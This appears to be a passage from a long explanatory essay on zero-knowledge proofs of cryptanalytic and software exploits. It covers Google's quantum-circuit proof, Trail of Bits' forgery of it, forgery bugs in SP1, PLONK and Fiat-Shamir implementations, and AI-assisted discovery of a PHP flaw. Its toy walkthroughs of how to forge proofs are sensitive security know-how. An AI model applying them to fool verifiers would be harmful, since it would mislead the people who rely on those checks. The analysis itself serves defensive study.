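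The team also appealed to a custom in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and publish the details only after there has been time for a repair. They often wait longer if the flaw is hard to fix, as it is when a whole currency's cryptography must be replaced. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) added that the company had engaged with the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose in the same way.

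### One step, tested 9,024 times

An ordinary computer cannot simulate the whole attack, so Google could not run it inside a zkVM. Its proof instead concerns one step, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for nearly all the computation. In a real attack, the quantum computer would perform this step on a superposition of a huge number of inputs. But the step is ordinary arithmetic, and the team built its circuits from a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate for one input at a time.

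The first statement was that the team had a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations, and that this circuit had added points correctly on 9,024 test inputs. The second statement was the same, except that the limits were 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

Getting from there to the whole attack takes some arithmetic. Shor's algorithm uses two 256-bit numbers to control the additions. Handling 16 bits at a time gives 2·256/16 = 32 additions. A table can supply the result of the first one, and extra work on an ordinary computer can replace the last three, which leaves 28. Each addition also spends 3·2¹⁶ = 196,608 Toffoli gates on looking up points in a table. The total for the first circuit is

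28 · (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

which is within the claimed 90 million. The second circuit comes to about 64 million. The table needs another 16 qubits, so the totals are 1,191 and 1,441.

The proof does not cover this calculation. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof would not catch an error in any other part of the attack. The firm, which audits cryptographic software, still considered the reasoning sound because the methods were well established. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits is less certain because it assumes that hardware at that scale will be as accurate as today's small machines.

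To make the proof, the team wrote a checking program and ran it in SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). The program took the circuit as secret input and published a hash of it as a commitment. It then generated the test inputs, ran the circuit on each, counted the qubits and gates, and compared the counts with the limits. The team converted the resulting proof into a compact form called Groth16, because SP1's ordinary proofs do not hide their input.

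The team derived the test inputs from a hash of the circuit, much as the prover in Fiat and Shamir's scheme derives its challenge from a hash. Any change to the circuit changes all the tests, so the team could not choose inputs that its circuit handled well.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot show that a circuit is always right. A circuit that gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with probability (1 − e)⁹⁰²⁴.

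| Inputs the circuit gets wrong | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 1 in 2¹³⁰ |
| 0.1% | 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.41 |

The middle row provides less assurance than it appears to, because the prover runs the tests in private. A prover whose circuit failed could swap two gates whose order doesn't matter, get a new set of inputs and try again. If the circuit was wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the prover would need about 8,300 attempts on average, which is not many for a large company. At an error rate of 1%, the search would be infeasible, so Babbush and colleagues claim only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs.

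They argue that this is good enough, because Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time if 1% of the superposition is wrong. Symbolic Software objects that the attack chains 28 additions together and that the paper does not work out how their errors build up. If each addition spoiled a different 1%, about a quarter of the superposition would be wrong by the end. An attacker might then have to run the algorithm several times, but could still recover the private key.

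### The forgery

On 17 April, Trail of Bits announced a better result than Google's, with a proof for a circuit it did not have. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's verification software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company's researcher Keegan Ryan had found flaws in Google's checking program.

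The proof system itself worked correctly, since the checking program really had accepted Ryan's secret input. But the program had two kinds of flaw.

One was a lack of memory safety. The program read the secret circuit without checking that it was properly formed, so a malformed circuit could carry out Toffoli gates that the program did not count. Ryan's circuit really used almost 6 million of them. Ryan presumes the programmers turned off the usual safeguards because every extra check increases the computation needed to produce the proof.

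The other was an error of logic. The gates of a quantum circuit have to be reversible, which means their inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The simulator did not enforce this rule, so it accepted operations that erase information. Arithmetic needs much less memory when intermediate results can be erased. Ryan's circuit added points correctly, but no quantum computer could have run it.

Experts could see at once that a count of zero Toffoli gates was false, but Ryan could have made the program report any number. A forger who chose 1.9 million would have seemed to improve modestly on Google's result, and nothing in the proof would have shown that the number was false.

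Google repaired the program and issued new proofs. A cryptography archive lists a 15 April revision of the paper by Babbush and colleagues, with a note that it fixes a bug affecting soundness. The circuits had not changed, and they passed the corrected program's checks, so Google's claims stood. But for the first 16 days, anyone who trusted the proof was relying on a program that would have accepted a false claim.

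Ryan credits Google with making the discovery possible by publishing the simulator with thorough instructions. The forgery undermined the proof's soundness but not its secrecy, and Ryan could still only guess at how Google's circuits worked.

### The secret gets out

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, worked out how to build such circuits and published a complete design with its code on 1 June. The table compares the figures in his paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), with Google's. The last column applies the formula for 28 additions to each circuit.

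| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates for one addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

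Schrottenloher's circuits use about 90% of their Toffoli gates to multiply and divide modulo a large prime. They have to replace a number y with x·y while keeping x, and they have very little spare memory. Earlier designs calculated 1/x as a separate step. His design uses a trick that is easy to follow when multiplying 5 by 3 modulo 7.

The circuit starts with the pair (7, 3) and shrinks it in steps. If the second number is odd, the circuit puts the larger number second and subtracts the first from it. Whether or not it subtracted, it then halves the second number. The pair becomes (3, 2), (3, 1), (1, 1) and finally (1, 0). At each step the circuit records whether it swapped the numbers and whether it subtracted. The last pair is (1, 0) whatever the starting number was, so the record now holds all the information the circuit needs about the 3.

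The circuit runs the record backwards from (5, 0). Starting from (1, 0) would give (7, 3) again, so starting from (5, 0) makes every number five times as large and gives (35, 15), which is (0, 1) modulo 7. The 1 is the answer, because 3·5 = 15 is 1 modulo 7. Finally, the circuit turns the record back into the 3. This saves memory because the circuit never has to store the 3 and the record at the same time, and the record can grow into the space freed by the shrinking numbers.

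Schrottenloher found this idea in an earlier Google paper, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, October 2025). The paper introduced it for a quantum algorithm that solves a type of optimization problem, in a version that used polynomials instead of whole numbers. The technique was Gidney's, and a November 2026 revision of the paper confirms that Google's withheld circuits used a whole-number version of it. Gidney says the team always knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could put the pieces together.

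Schrottenloher tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs without a failure. A circuit that was wrong on one input in 10,000 would pass such a test 37% of the time. His simulation also did not follow every gate, to save time. His testing was therefore weaker evidence than Google's, but his code is public, so anyone can run more tests or look for mistakes in the design.

Google's algorithm stayed secret until somebody else worked it out. Schrottenloher's design appeared on 1 June, 63 days after Google submitted its paper on 30 March. Bischoff writes that the secret lasted only a few days, but the original sources do not support this. The forgery came before Schrottenloher's design but revealed no part of the circuits. The zero-knowledge property held, and nobody ever extracted the circuits from the proof. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) still described Google's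 circuit as unpublished.

Others soon did better than both. Long and colleagues describe an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Entrants could build on one another's published entries. By 26 July the best circuit had 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, a product less than half that of Google's best circuit. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, because the circuit received one of the two points as ordinary data. A version without that advantage had 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) reports that by 12 November the leading entry had 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 gates.

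### Gidney's verdict

On the day Schrottenloher's design appeared, Gidney congratulated him and wrote of such research: "We should just publish openly." Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and he now thought the proof had negligible benefits and many drawbacks. A proof draws attention to the problem, and rivals can learn from it that a solution exists and who has it. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation was another of the paper's authors and took part in the contest. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that he called the affair "academic censorship with ZK".

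The best argument for the proof is that it gave defenders checked numbers to plan with for two months, or about six weeks counting from the repair of the checking program. Some acted quickly. In April the internet company Cloudflare, citing "credible new research", brought its deadline for making all its products resistant to quantum computers forward to 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. Symbolic Software advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography from the start, although it also called for independent teams to reproduce Google's result.

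It is hard to say how much of this was due to the proof. On the day of Google's announcement, the company Oratomic published an estimate that a different type of quantum computer could break a similar curve with only 10,000 physical qubits. Cloudflare considered this the bigger breakthrough, even though Oratomic had explained only its basic approach and deliberately left out crucial details. Google's reputation alone might have been enough to persuade the same people.

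Open publication would have given defenders the same numbers and a way to check them. Marin Ivezic, a quantum-risk consultant, welcomed Schrottenloher's design in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), writing that security teams could now use the figures with confidence because anyone could reproduce them. The 63 days of secrecy had kept the circuits from attackers, but those attackers had no quantum computer to run them on.

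But the objections to publishing were unresolved, so Google's likely alternatives to the proof were to announce the numbers without evidence or to say nothing. Cryptocurrency owners could have dismissed a bare announcement as scaremongering, whereas the proof let them check the size of the circuits without taking Google's word for it.

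## Can the proof be trusted when the prover may be the better cryptographer?

A state that receives a proof of capability from a rival has to ask whether the rival could have faked it. A rival that claims to have found a flaw in the state's power grid wants to be believed whether or not the flaw exists, and it may understand the proof system better than the state's engineers do.

A false proof can get past a verifier in three ways. The programmers may have coded the statement wrongly, so a prover can satisfy it without the capability. The proof software may have a bug. Or somebody may have broken the mathematics behind the proof system, possibly with a method only the prover knows.

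### Mistakes in the statement

Trail of Bits fooled Google's verifier through a badly written checking program. A flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash was more serious because real money was at stake. Zcash lets people hide their payments, and each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that the payer has the money and is not creating more. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026), Wilcox, McGee and Hornby explain that the circuit for Orchard, one part of the system, lacked a constraint on an elliptic-curve multiplication, so the check passed even when the prover put in false values.

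A toy circuit shows how this can happen. The circuit is meant to prove that a secret number x, which the prover committed to earlier, satisfies 4·x = 20. It copies x into a new cell, w, and checks that 4·w = 20. If the programmers forget the equation w = x, a prover that committed to x = 9 can put 5 in w, and every remaining equation holds.

The flaw was in Orchard from its launch in May 2022. Taylor Hornby, a security engineer hired to look for such problems, found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Hornby wrote a working exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Zcash's developers fixed the flaw within days, and the currency lost about half its value after they disclosed it, according to Bloomberg.

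Many of the world's best cryptographers had studied Zcash during those four years. A checking program written for one threat against one rival would get much less attention. Cheating is also hard to discover afterwards. Nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether a thief used the flaw before Hornby found it, because the proofs hide the payments an investigator would need to see. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier use unlikely, partly because few people had the necessary skill and tools. That gives some reassurance about thieves, but less about a hostile state, which may have better AI models than the people who reviewed the circuit.

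### Bugs in the proof software

Even a correct checking program is no use if the software can "prove" a run that never happened. LambdaClass's *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two bugs in version 3.4.0 of SP1, the zkVM that Google used for its quantum claim.

SP1 tied a program's public output to its calculations only when the program reached its end. If the program stopped early, no equation constrained the output. SP1 divides a long run into segments and merges their proofs, and a separate check should have caught an early stop by requiring the last segment to show that the program finished. But in the first stage of merging, SP1 skipped that check if the prover had marked the run as complete.

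A forger could therefore stop the program just as its main part began, write in any output, discard the rest of the run and mark it as complete. LambdaClass and its partners produced valid proofs that 42 is a prime number and that they held the private key to the address named in Bitcoin's first block. They did not alter the programs being proved, so a rival that had read every line of those programs would have found nothing wrong. However, a later compression stage still made the missing check, so the forger could not have converted the proof into Groth16, the compact form that Google published.

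In *00*, Nguyen (2022) reports an even simpler forgery against software for PLONK, another widely used proof system. The verifier accepted a proof made entirely of zeros. In theory, the attack should have failed, because the zeros cancelled only one of the two terms in the final equation. But the software detected that the zeros were not valid points on the curve and continued without rejecting them. It also computed the inverse of zero as zero, so when it rescaled two points together, the zero in one turned the other into zero as well, and the equation balanced.

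Several teams can also make the same mistake independently. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found the same kind of bug in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each left some value out of the hash that determines the challenge, so a prover could see the challenge before choosing that value.

Schnorr's protocol shows why this is fatal. Suppose the software hashes t but leaves out the public number y. A cheat sends t = 13 and gets the challenge 3. It picks the answer 4, then looks for a y that satisfies 2⁴ = 13·y³ modulo 23. The number 12 works because, modulo 23, 12³ is 3 and 13·3 is 16, which is 2⁴. The cheat now has a valid proof that it knows which power of 2 gives 12, without ever having worked it out. With a large modulus, the cheat can still find such a y easily, even though the exponent is hard to find.

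OtterSec could use the bugs to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Each repair took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec blames academic papers that describe a live conversation and leave the hashing to programmers. It also blames software in which the developers of each module assume that another module has done the hashing. Ordinary tests miss the problem because they run an honest prover. According to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, Trail of Bits had already described this kind of bug in 2022.

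### Proofs and arguments

Even with perfect software, the verifier would still have to trust the mathematics. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) distinguish a proof, which is sound against any prover however powerful, from an argument, in which the verifier has to rely on an assumption, usually that the prover cannot solve some hard problem. Most practical systems, including zkVMs, produce arguments, although people usually call them proofs.

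The difference often comes from the commitments. With the numbers from Schnorr's protocol, a prover could commit to a secret number m by picking a random r and sending 2ᵐ·13ʳ modulo 23. If m and r are both 1, the product is 26, which is 3 modulo 23. But m = 0 and r = 9 also give 3. Every possible m has an r that gives 3, so the verifier can't work out which m the prover chose, however much computing power it has.

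However, the prover is bound to m = 1 only if it cannot find the other pair. If it knows that 13 is 2⁷, it can find that pair with simple arithmetic and open the commitment as 0 or 1, whichever it needs. A protocol that uses these commitments is an argument, because its soundness depends on the prover being unable to compute discrete logarithms.

The prover could instead encrypt m so that the result can decrypt to only one value. The prover then cannot change its answer, whatever its computing power, but a verifier that breaks the encryption can read the secret. The colouring protocol of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson can use commitments of this kind, which makes it a true proof.

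An argument protects the verifier better when the prover and verifier interact live. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988), in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, point out that to cheat, the prover would have to break the cryptographic assumption while the protocol was running, so a method that took months would be too slow. The verifier loses this protection if the prover sends a finished file, which the prover may have spent years preparing.

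### Why Groth16 cannot vouch for a broken curve

Groth16 depends on a secret that nobody is supposed to know. Before anyone can make a proof, a setup procedure picks a random number τ, multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by τ, τ² and so on, publishes the results and destroys τ. The real setup also uses a few other secrets, but τ is enough to show the danger.

In simplified form, the prover combines all the circuit's equations into one polynomial, E(x), that records their errors. If there are two equations, E(1) is the error in the first and E(2) the error in the second. If both equations hold, E(x) is divisible by (x − 1)(x − 2), and the prover can calculate the quotient, H(x). The verifier checks that E(x) = H(x)·(x − 1)(x − 2), but only at the hidden point x = τ.

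Suppose a cheat has E(x) = x, so that both equations fail. No polynomial H(x) will satisfy the check everywhere. But if the cheat learns that τ is 5, it needs only one number h for which 5 = h·4·3 modulo 23. The false proof passes with h = 10, because 10·12 = 120, which is 5 modulo 23.

Finding τ from the published points is a discrete logarithm problem. 0xsoftboi, in *post quantum proof shor breaks anyway*, notes that Groth16 proofs on blockchains almost always use the BN254 curve, and that a large quantum computer could recover the setup secret with Shor's algorithm. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* estimates that the machine would need to be about as large as one that could attack Bitcoin's curve. It would have to do the calculation only once, and the forger could then make false proofs on an ordinary computer.

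Suppose a state claims that its secret machine can break any elliptic curve of this size in ten minutes, and offers a Groth16 proof. If it has such a machine, it could have made an equally valid proof that the attack takes one minute, or that it can also switch off the rival's power grid. The proof therefore cannot support any of the details of the state's claim.

A forged proof would still be evidence that the prover had either broken the proof's own curve or obtained a copy of the setup secret. But the rival can test for a break much more directly by sending some new public keys and asking for the private keys. Schnorr's protocol also avoids the forgery problem. A prover that can compute discrete logarithms passes because it can find the exponent, so its claim is true.

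Google's claim avoided this problem because Google had a circuit but no machine to run it on. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the "practical irony" that a large enough quantum computer could forge their proof, and rely on the fact that none exists. If somebody builds one, the proof will remain useful only to people who can confirm that it was made before then.

A prover might also find a fast way to compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers and keep it secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Nobody has published a fast method for computing discrete logarithms on BN254, but a rival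 cannot rule out that the prover has one.

In November 2026, The Block reported that Zakura, a team that works on Zcash's infrastructure, had urged users to act on such a fear by moving their money out of Sapling, an older part of the system that uses Groth16. Zakura cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and unsubstantiated rumours about factoring, but conceded that a practical break of Sapling's cryptography was "highly speculative".

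### Which side has to trust the other

A cleverer protocol probably cannot protect both sides completely. Perfect zero-knowledge means the simulator's records have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the conversation. Fortnow showed in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* that if a class of statements has perfect zero-knowledge proofs, a short conversation can also convince a verifier that a false statement in that class is false.

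For the colouring puzzle, this would mean a short conversation that convinces somebody a network has no valid colouring. Showing a colouring is easy, but ruling out every colouring seems much harder. Because the puzzle is NP-complete, a short conversation of this kind would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of problems. NP, near the bottom, contains questions of the form "is there a solution?" Higher levels contain questions like "is there a move that wins whatever the opponent replies?", with more alternating moves at each level. Most complexity theorists do not expect the hierarchy to collapse, which would mean that beyond some level, adding alternations no longer makes problems harder.

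*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Finite Field Arithmetic* (Cramer and Damgård, 1997) describes the resulting choice between proofs and arguments. A proof can be sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but its secrecy then depends on an assumption about the verifier's power. With an argument, the secret can be safe even from an unlimited verifier, but soundness then depends on an assumption about the prover's power. Methods that work for any NP statement, including those used for exploit proofs, face this trade-off. Some narrower problems avoid it, such as proving knowledge of a square root modulo 77.

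Brassard and Crépeau mention another solution, in which the verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate. This replaces the assumption about computing power with a physical one, because the rival would have to be sure that two of its enemy's machines were not in contact during the test.

A holder that wants to keep its method secret forever will prefer an argument. A rival that suspects the holder is the better cryptographer should insist on a true proof. The holder may be able to agree, because if it really is the better cryptographer, it is well placed to choose encryption that the rival cannot break. Brassard and Crépeau warn that a verifier can keep attacking the record of such a proof indefinitely. But software flaws lose their value over time, and a rival that takes ten years to decipher the record may find a flaw in a program it no longer uses.

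The two sides would have to carry out this proof live, with the rival choosing the challenges. If a hash function generated the challenges instead, the proof could be a file, but trusting it would again require an assumption about what the prover cannot do.

### Making a false proof harder

Proof systems built only on hashes have no setup secret for a quantum computer to recover. The proofs for the MSP430 locks use such systems, as do the proofs SP1 makes before converting them to Groth16. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* predicts that quantum computers will weaken these systems but not break them, so designers can compensate with longer hashes and more checks. But SP1's hash-based proofs, unlike its Groth16 ones, do not hide the secret input.

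Hash-based proofs are still arguments, and the Fiat-Shamir method, the usual way of making them non-interactive, has a theoretical weakness. Cryptographers justify the method by treating the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. They had long known of artificial protocols for which this reasoning fails, but Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that it can also fail for GKR, a standard protocol that checks a calculation layer by layer. A live verifier that chooses its own random challenges avoids this problem, but the proof then can't be passed on to convince others.

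Another precaution is to have a computer check the code, as Anthropic did with its slower FlashProve verifier. After the Orchard flaw, Zcash opened a replacement called Ironwood on 28 July 2026, with more than 2,700 Lean theorems supporting the claim that nobody can counterfeit money in it. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* notes that these theorems rest on stated cryptographic assumptions. Ironwood still relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and according to Zcash's specification, a prover who could compute them could break it.

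Formal verification also covers only the parts of a system that someone has verified. Singh's *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (2026) describes three bugs found in the hashing code beside a formally verified circuit, one of which let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that human experts still have to check that the theorem is the right one. Published security proofs can contain mistakes too. zkSecurity reports that Google Research used Gemini to find a bug in a cryptography paper about short non-interactive proofs.

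The rival could demand proofs from several independent systems, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. Suppose each of three systems has a 10% chance of containing a bug that allows forgery. If the bugs are independent, the chance that all three systems have one is 1 in 1,000. OtterSec's findings show that the bugs may not be independent. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a tool that can help by running the same program on many zkVMs and reporting important disagreements.

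Using more systems also increases the holder's risk. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 27%. If the checking program is wrong, all three zkVMs will produce valid proofs of the wrong thing even when they work correctly.

The best protection against this is a statement short enough for the rival's own experts to audit. LambdaClass argues that the number of critical bugs grows faster than the size and complexity of the code. A program that checks a claim to break encryption can be very short, whereas one that checks an exploit has to model a whole processor. The rival could write the exploit-checking program itself, and the holder could then inspect it for anything that might leak the secret before running it.

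## What does the rival learn from the proof, and what can it do with it?

A rival can check an exploit proof and be convinced by it without learning which bytes open its circuit breakers. Those bytes are the witness, which a zero-knowledge proof hides, but the rival has to read the full statement to know what the holder has proved. The rival can use every detail in the statement to look for the flaw. It can also act on just knowing that the flaw exists.

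### What the statement gives away

An exploit statement about the power grid would disclose at least four things:

- the program and its exact version, so the rival can leave its other software alone
- the forbidden outcome, such as reaching the instruction that opens a breaker, so the rival can work backwards from there
- an upper limit on the number of steps, which rules out any attack that takes longer
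- who holds the exploit, and a date by which the holder had it

The threat itself reveals the last item, whatever proof system the holder uses. A rival that knows the date can ask which outsiders had a copy of that version by then.

Cuéllar and colleagues warn that the statement being proved can reveal something about the secret input, even though the proof itself reveals nothing more. Their three Cheesecloth demonstrations made different amounts of information public.

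| Program | What the verifier learned | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Some image causes a memory error within 6,000 steps | The image, and where in the code the error occurs |
| FFmpeg | Some GIF makes the video decoder use memory outside a block within 76,000 steps | The contents of the GIF |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1f | Some request, of limited length, sends one user's password to another user within 1.3 million steps | Which feature the request abuses, and which check is missing |

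The OpenSSL statement also implicitly reveals that the password moved only by copying, loading and storing, because Cheesecloth's labels survive only if the program copies data without altering it. An engineer could therefore set aside the code that transforms data and look for places where OpenSSL copies memory into a reply, as it did in the Heartbleed bug.

Other details leak because revealing them reduces the computation the proof needs. Cheesecloth cannot handle exceptions, which many programs use to deal with errors, so it treats any run that throws one as invalid. A valid proof therefore shows that the attack throws none. Preparing the public inputs outside the proof shows that those inputs are not part of the secret. Some older systems leak far more. Buffet publishes a limit on the repetitions of every loop, and vRAM publishes every instruction that ran, from which a verifier could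 easily find the faulty code. Cuéllar and colleagues avoid both leaks. They call for a formal way to measure such leaks but leave it to future work.

Even two or three figures can help an expert. To stay below Google's published limit of 1,175 qubits, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had to fit one step, modular inversion, into the space of 2.59 numbers of 256 bits each. His version needed only 2.55, but it was allowed to erase information. The known reversible version of that method needs another 512 qubits, the space of two more numbers, to record its steps. Ryan concluded that if Google had used this method, it must have found a way to avoid the extra 512 qubits. Schrottenloher's design, published six weeks later, solved that problem.

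### Saying less

The holder can make the statement vaguer by raising the limit on steps, which requires only more computing time. Hiding GRIT's 5,000 steps under a limit of 79,000 would make the proof roughly as big as FFmpeg's, which took more than an hour, compared with a few minutes for GRIT's.

Broadening the forbidden outcome weakens the threat more. If the holder proves "a memory error occurs" instead of "the breaker opens", the rival has less idea where to look. But many memory errors only crash a program, and the rival may decide it can tolerate a crash.

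The holder could also name a hundred programs and prove that it can exploit at least one of them, which would leave the rival with a hundred programs to search. Cuéllar and colleagues mention a protocol called Stack that handles such either-or statements efficiently, although its developers tested it on pieces of code no longer than 50 lines. The rival could assume that the flaw is in the least important program, so the holder should list only programs whose failure would do about equal harm, such as the control systems of a hundred similar towns. The rival would then know that it could lose one town's system, a much smaller threat than losing the grid.

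### Why such secrets do not last

Gidney, who designed the circuits that Google withheld, gives three reasons to expect a secret behind a zero-knowledge proof to become known. Gidney was thinking of human researchers in a small field, and a rival whose AI systems can search code quickly is in a different position. The best evidence about such a rival comes from PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

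Gidney's first worry is that announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention, which Gidney thinks could easily multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem by a hundred. An AI rival does not need to recruit anyone, but it must decide where to use its computing power. The proof changes little if the rival already searches all its important software day and night. But if it has thousands of programs and can search only a few properly, it can use the proven statement to choose which one to search first.

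A rival that learns which program has a flaw may find the flaw quickly. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Twelve days later it found an exploitable flaw, and researchers at OpenAI found the same flaw that day. A third team found it without looking for it, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*. Sagi Tzadik of the security firm Wiz had asked an AI agent to test an attack on Drupal, a program for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that the attack had failed but that it had found a problem in PHP itself. The flaw had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

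These cases probably overstate the danger, since audits that find nothing don't make the news. Calif also relied partly on human expertise, and its researcher Ryan Austin cautioned in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Still, three teams found related flaws within about two weeks. Searchers with similar models may well find the same flaws at the same time, so a holder that found its exploit with AI should expect others to find it too. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has.

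What happened next suggests how searchers react to news of a flaw. On 20 October, a day before the patch came out, a user of the Hacker News forum leaked some information about the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers received the first request resembling an exploit about 16 hours before the patch.

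The leak may not explain all of this. Somebody had already tried an exploit on 17 October, and TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that one company allegedly published software containing the fixes a few hours early. Attempting an exploit was also easier than making it work. Most of the publicly shared exploits did not work reliably, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records no successful attack on its own decoys until 28 October, a week after the patch showed everyone where to look for the flaws.

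Gidney's second reason is that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. He gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A proof similarly helps an AI system that searches for flaws, because the system no longer has to decide when to give up. Suppose 10% of programs like this one contain an exploitable flaw, and a thorough search finds it half the time. After one failed search, the chance that this program contains a flaw drops to about 5%, so the system has better odds with another program. A valid proof raises the chance to 100%, where it stays however many searches fail.

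PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024, but they could not see how anyone would exploit it and did not treat it as urgent. Tzadik at first assumed that the AI agent had made a mistake. A zero-knowledge proof from somebody with a working exploit would have shown both Tzadik and the maintainers that the problem could be exploited, without revealing any of the method.

The third reason is that a proof shows who holds the secret, and somebody could then beat them until they give it up, which cryptographers call rubber-hose cryptanalysis. Gidney adds that if large quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" to publish a proof that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. A prover who wants to deter a rival can't avoid this problem by staying anonymous, because the rival has to know who is making the threat.

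A rival with capable AI can also try to get the secret by breaking into the holder's computers. If the holder is an AI system, the rival can try to steal the model and question a copy as often as it likes. Each person or machine that knows the secret gives the rival another target. The PHP fix involved about 15 people from several organizations for weeks, and Infosecurity Magazine says it is still unclear how the attacker of 17 October had learned of the flaws.

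### How long would the exploit last?

A simple model shows what a faster search does to a deterrent. If the rival has the same chance p of finding the flaw each day, the exploit survives n days with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the rival's routine checks had a 0.5% chance per day of finding the flaw in its grid software before the proof. After the proof, the rival puts ten times as much effort into checking that software. If the searches are independent, the daily chance becomes 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

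| Chance of discovery per day | Survives 30 days | Survives 90 days | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 64% | 200 days |
| 2% | 55% | 16% | 50 days |
| 5% | 21% | 1% | 20 days |

These rates are illustrative, but 5% seems possible for a well-equipped rival, given Calif's twelve days. At that rate, the exploit would be of little use for lasting deterrence.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rival's chance of finding the flaw stays the same every day. Copies of one AI model tend to try the same ideas, so if the first thousand miss a flaw, the next thousand may miss it too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival cannot find the flaw, and that otherwise it has a 5% chance of finding it each day. The exploit then has a 61% chance of surviving 30 days, not 21%. If it does survive, there is an 82% chance that the rival cannot find the flaw, and the exploit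 may last until the rival gets a better model.

The rival also needs time to fix a flaw after finding it. The PHP patch came 71 days after Calif's discovery because the repair required major changes to the language's engine. If the grid software takes ten days to repair, the rival must find the flaw by day 20 to block the exploit by day 30, so the chance that the exploit still works on day 30 rises from 21% to 36%.

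The holder can improve its odds of keeping a working exploit by proving that it has several. If each of three exploits has an independent 5% chance of being closed each day, the chance that at least one survives the month is 52%. But the exploits may not be independent, since a single search could find all three and a single repair could close them.

The holder may not know when its exploit has stopped working. The rival has no reason to announce that it has found the flaw, and it might leave a decoy in place to record the attack. The holder could check that the exploit still works, and renew the threat, by proving it again for each new version of the software, but it would need a copy of every version. If the proofs stopped after an update, the rival could guess that the update had closed the flaw and compare the two versions to find out which change did it.

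### Living without the system

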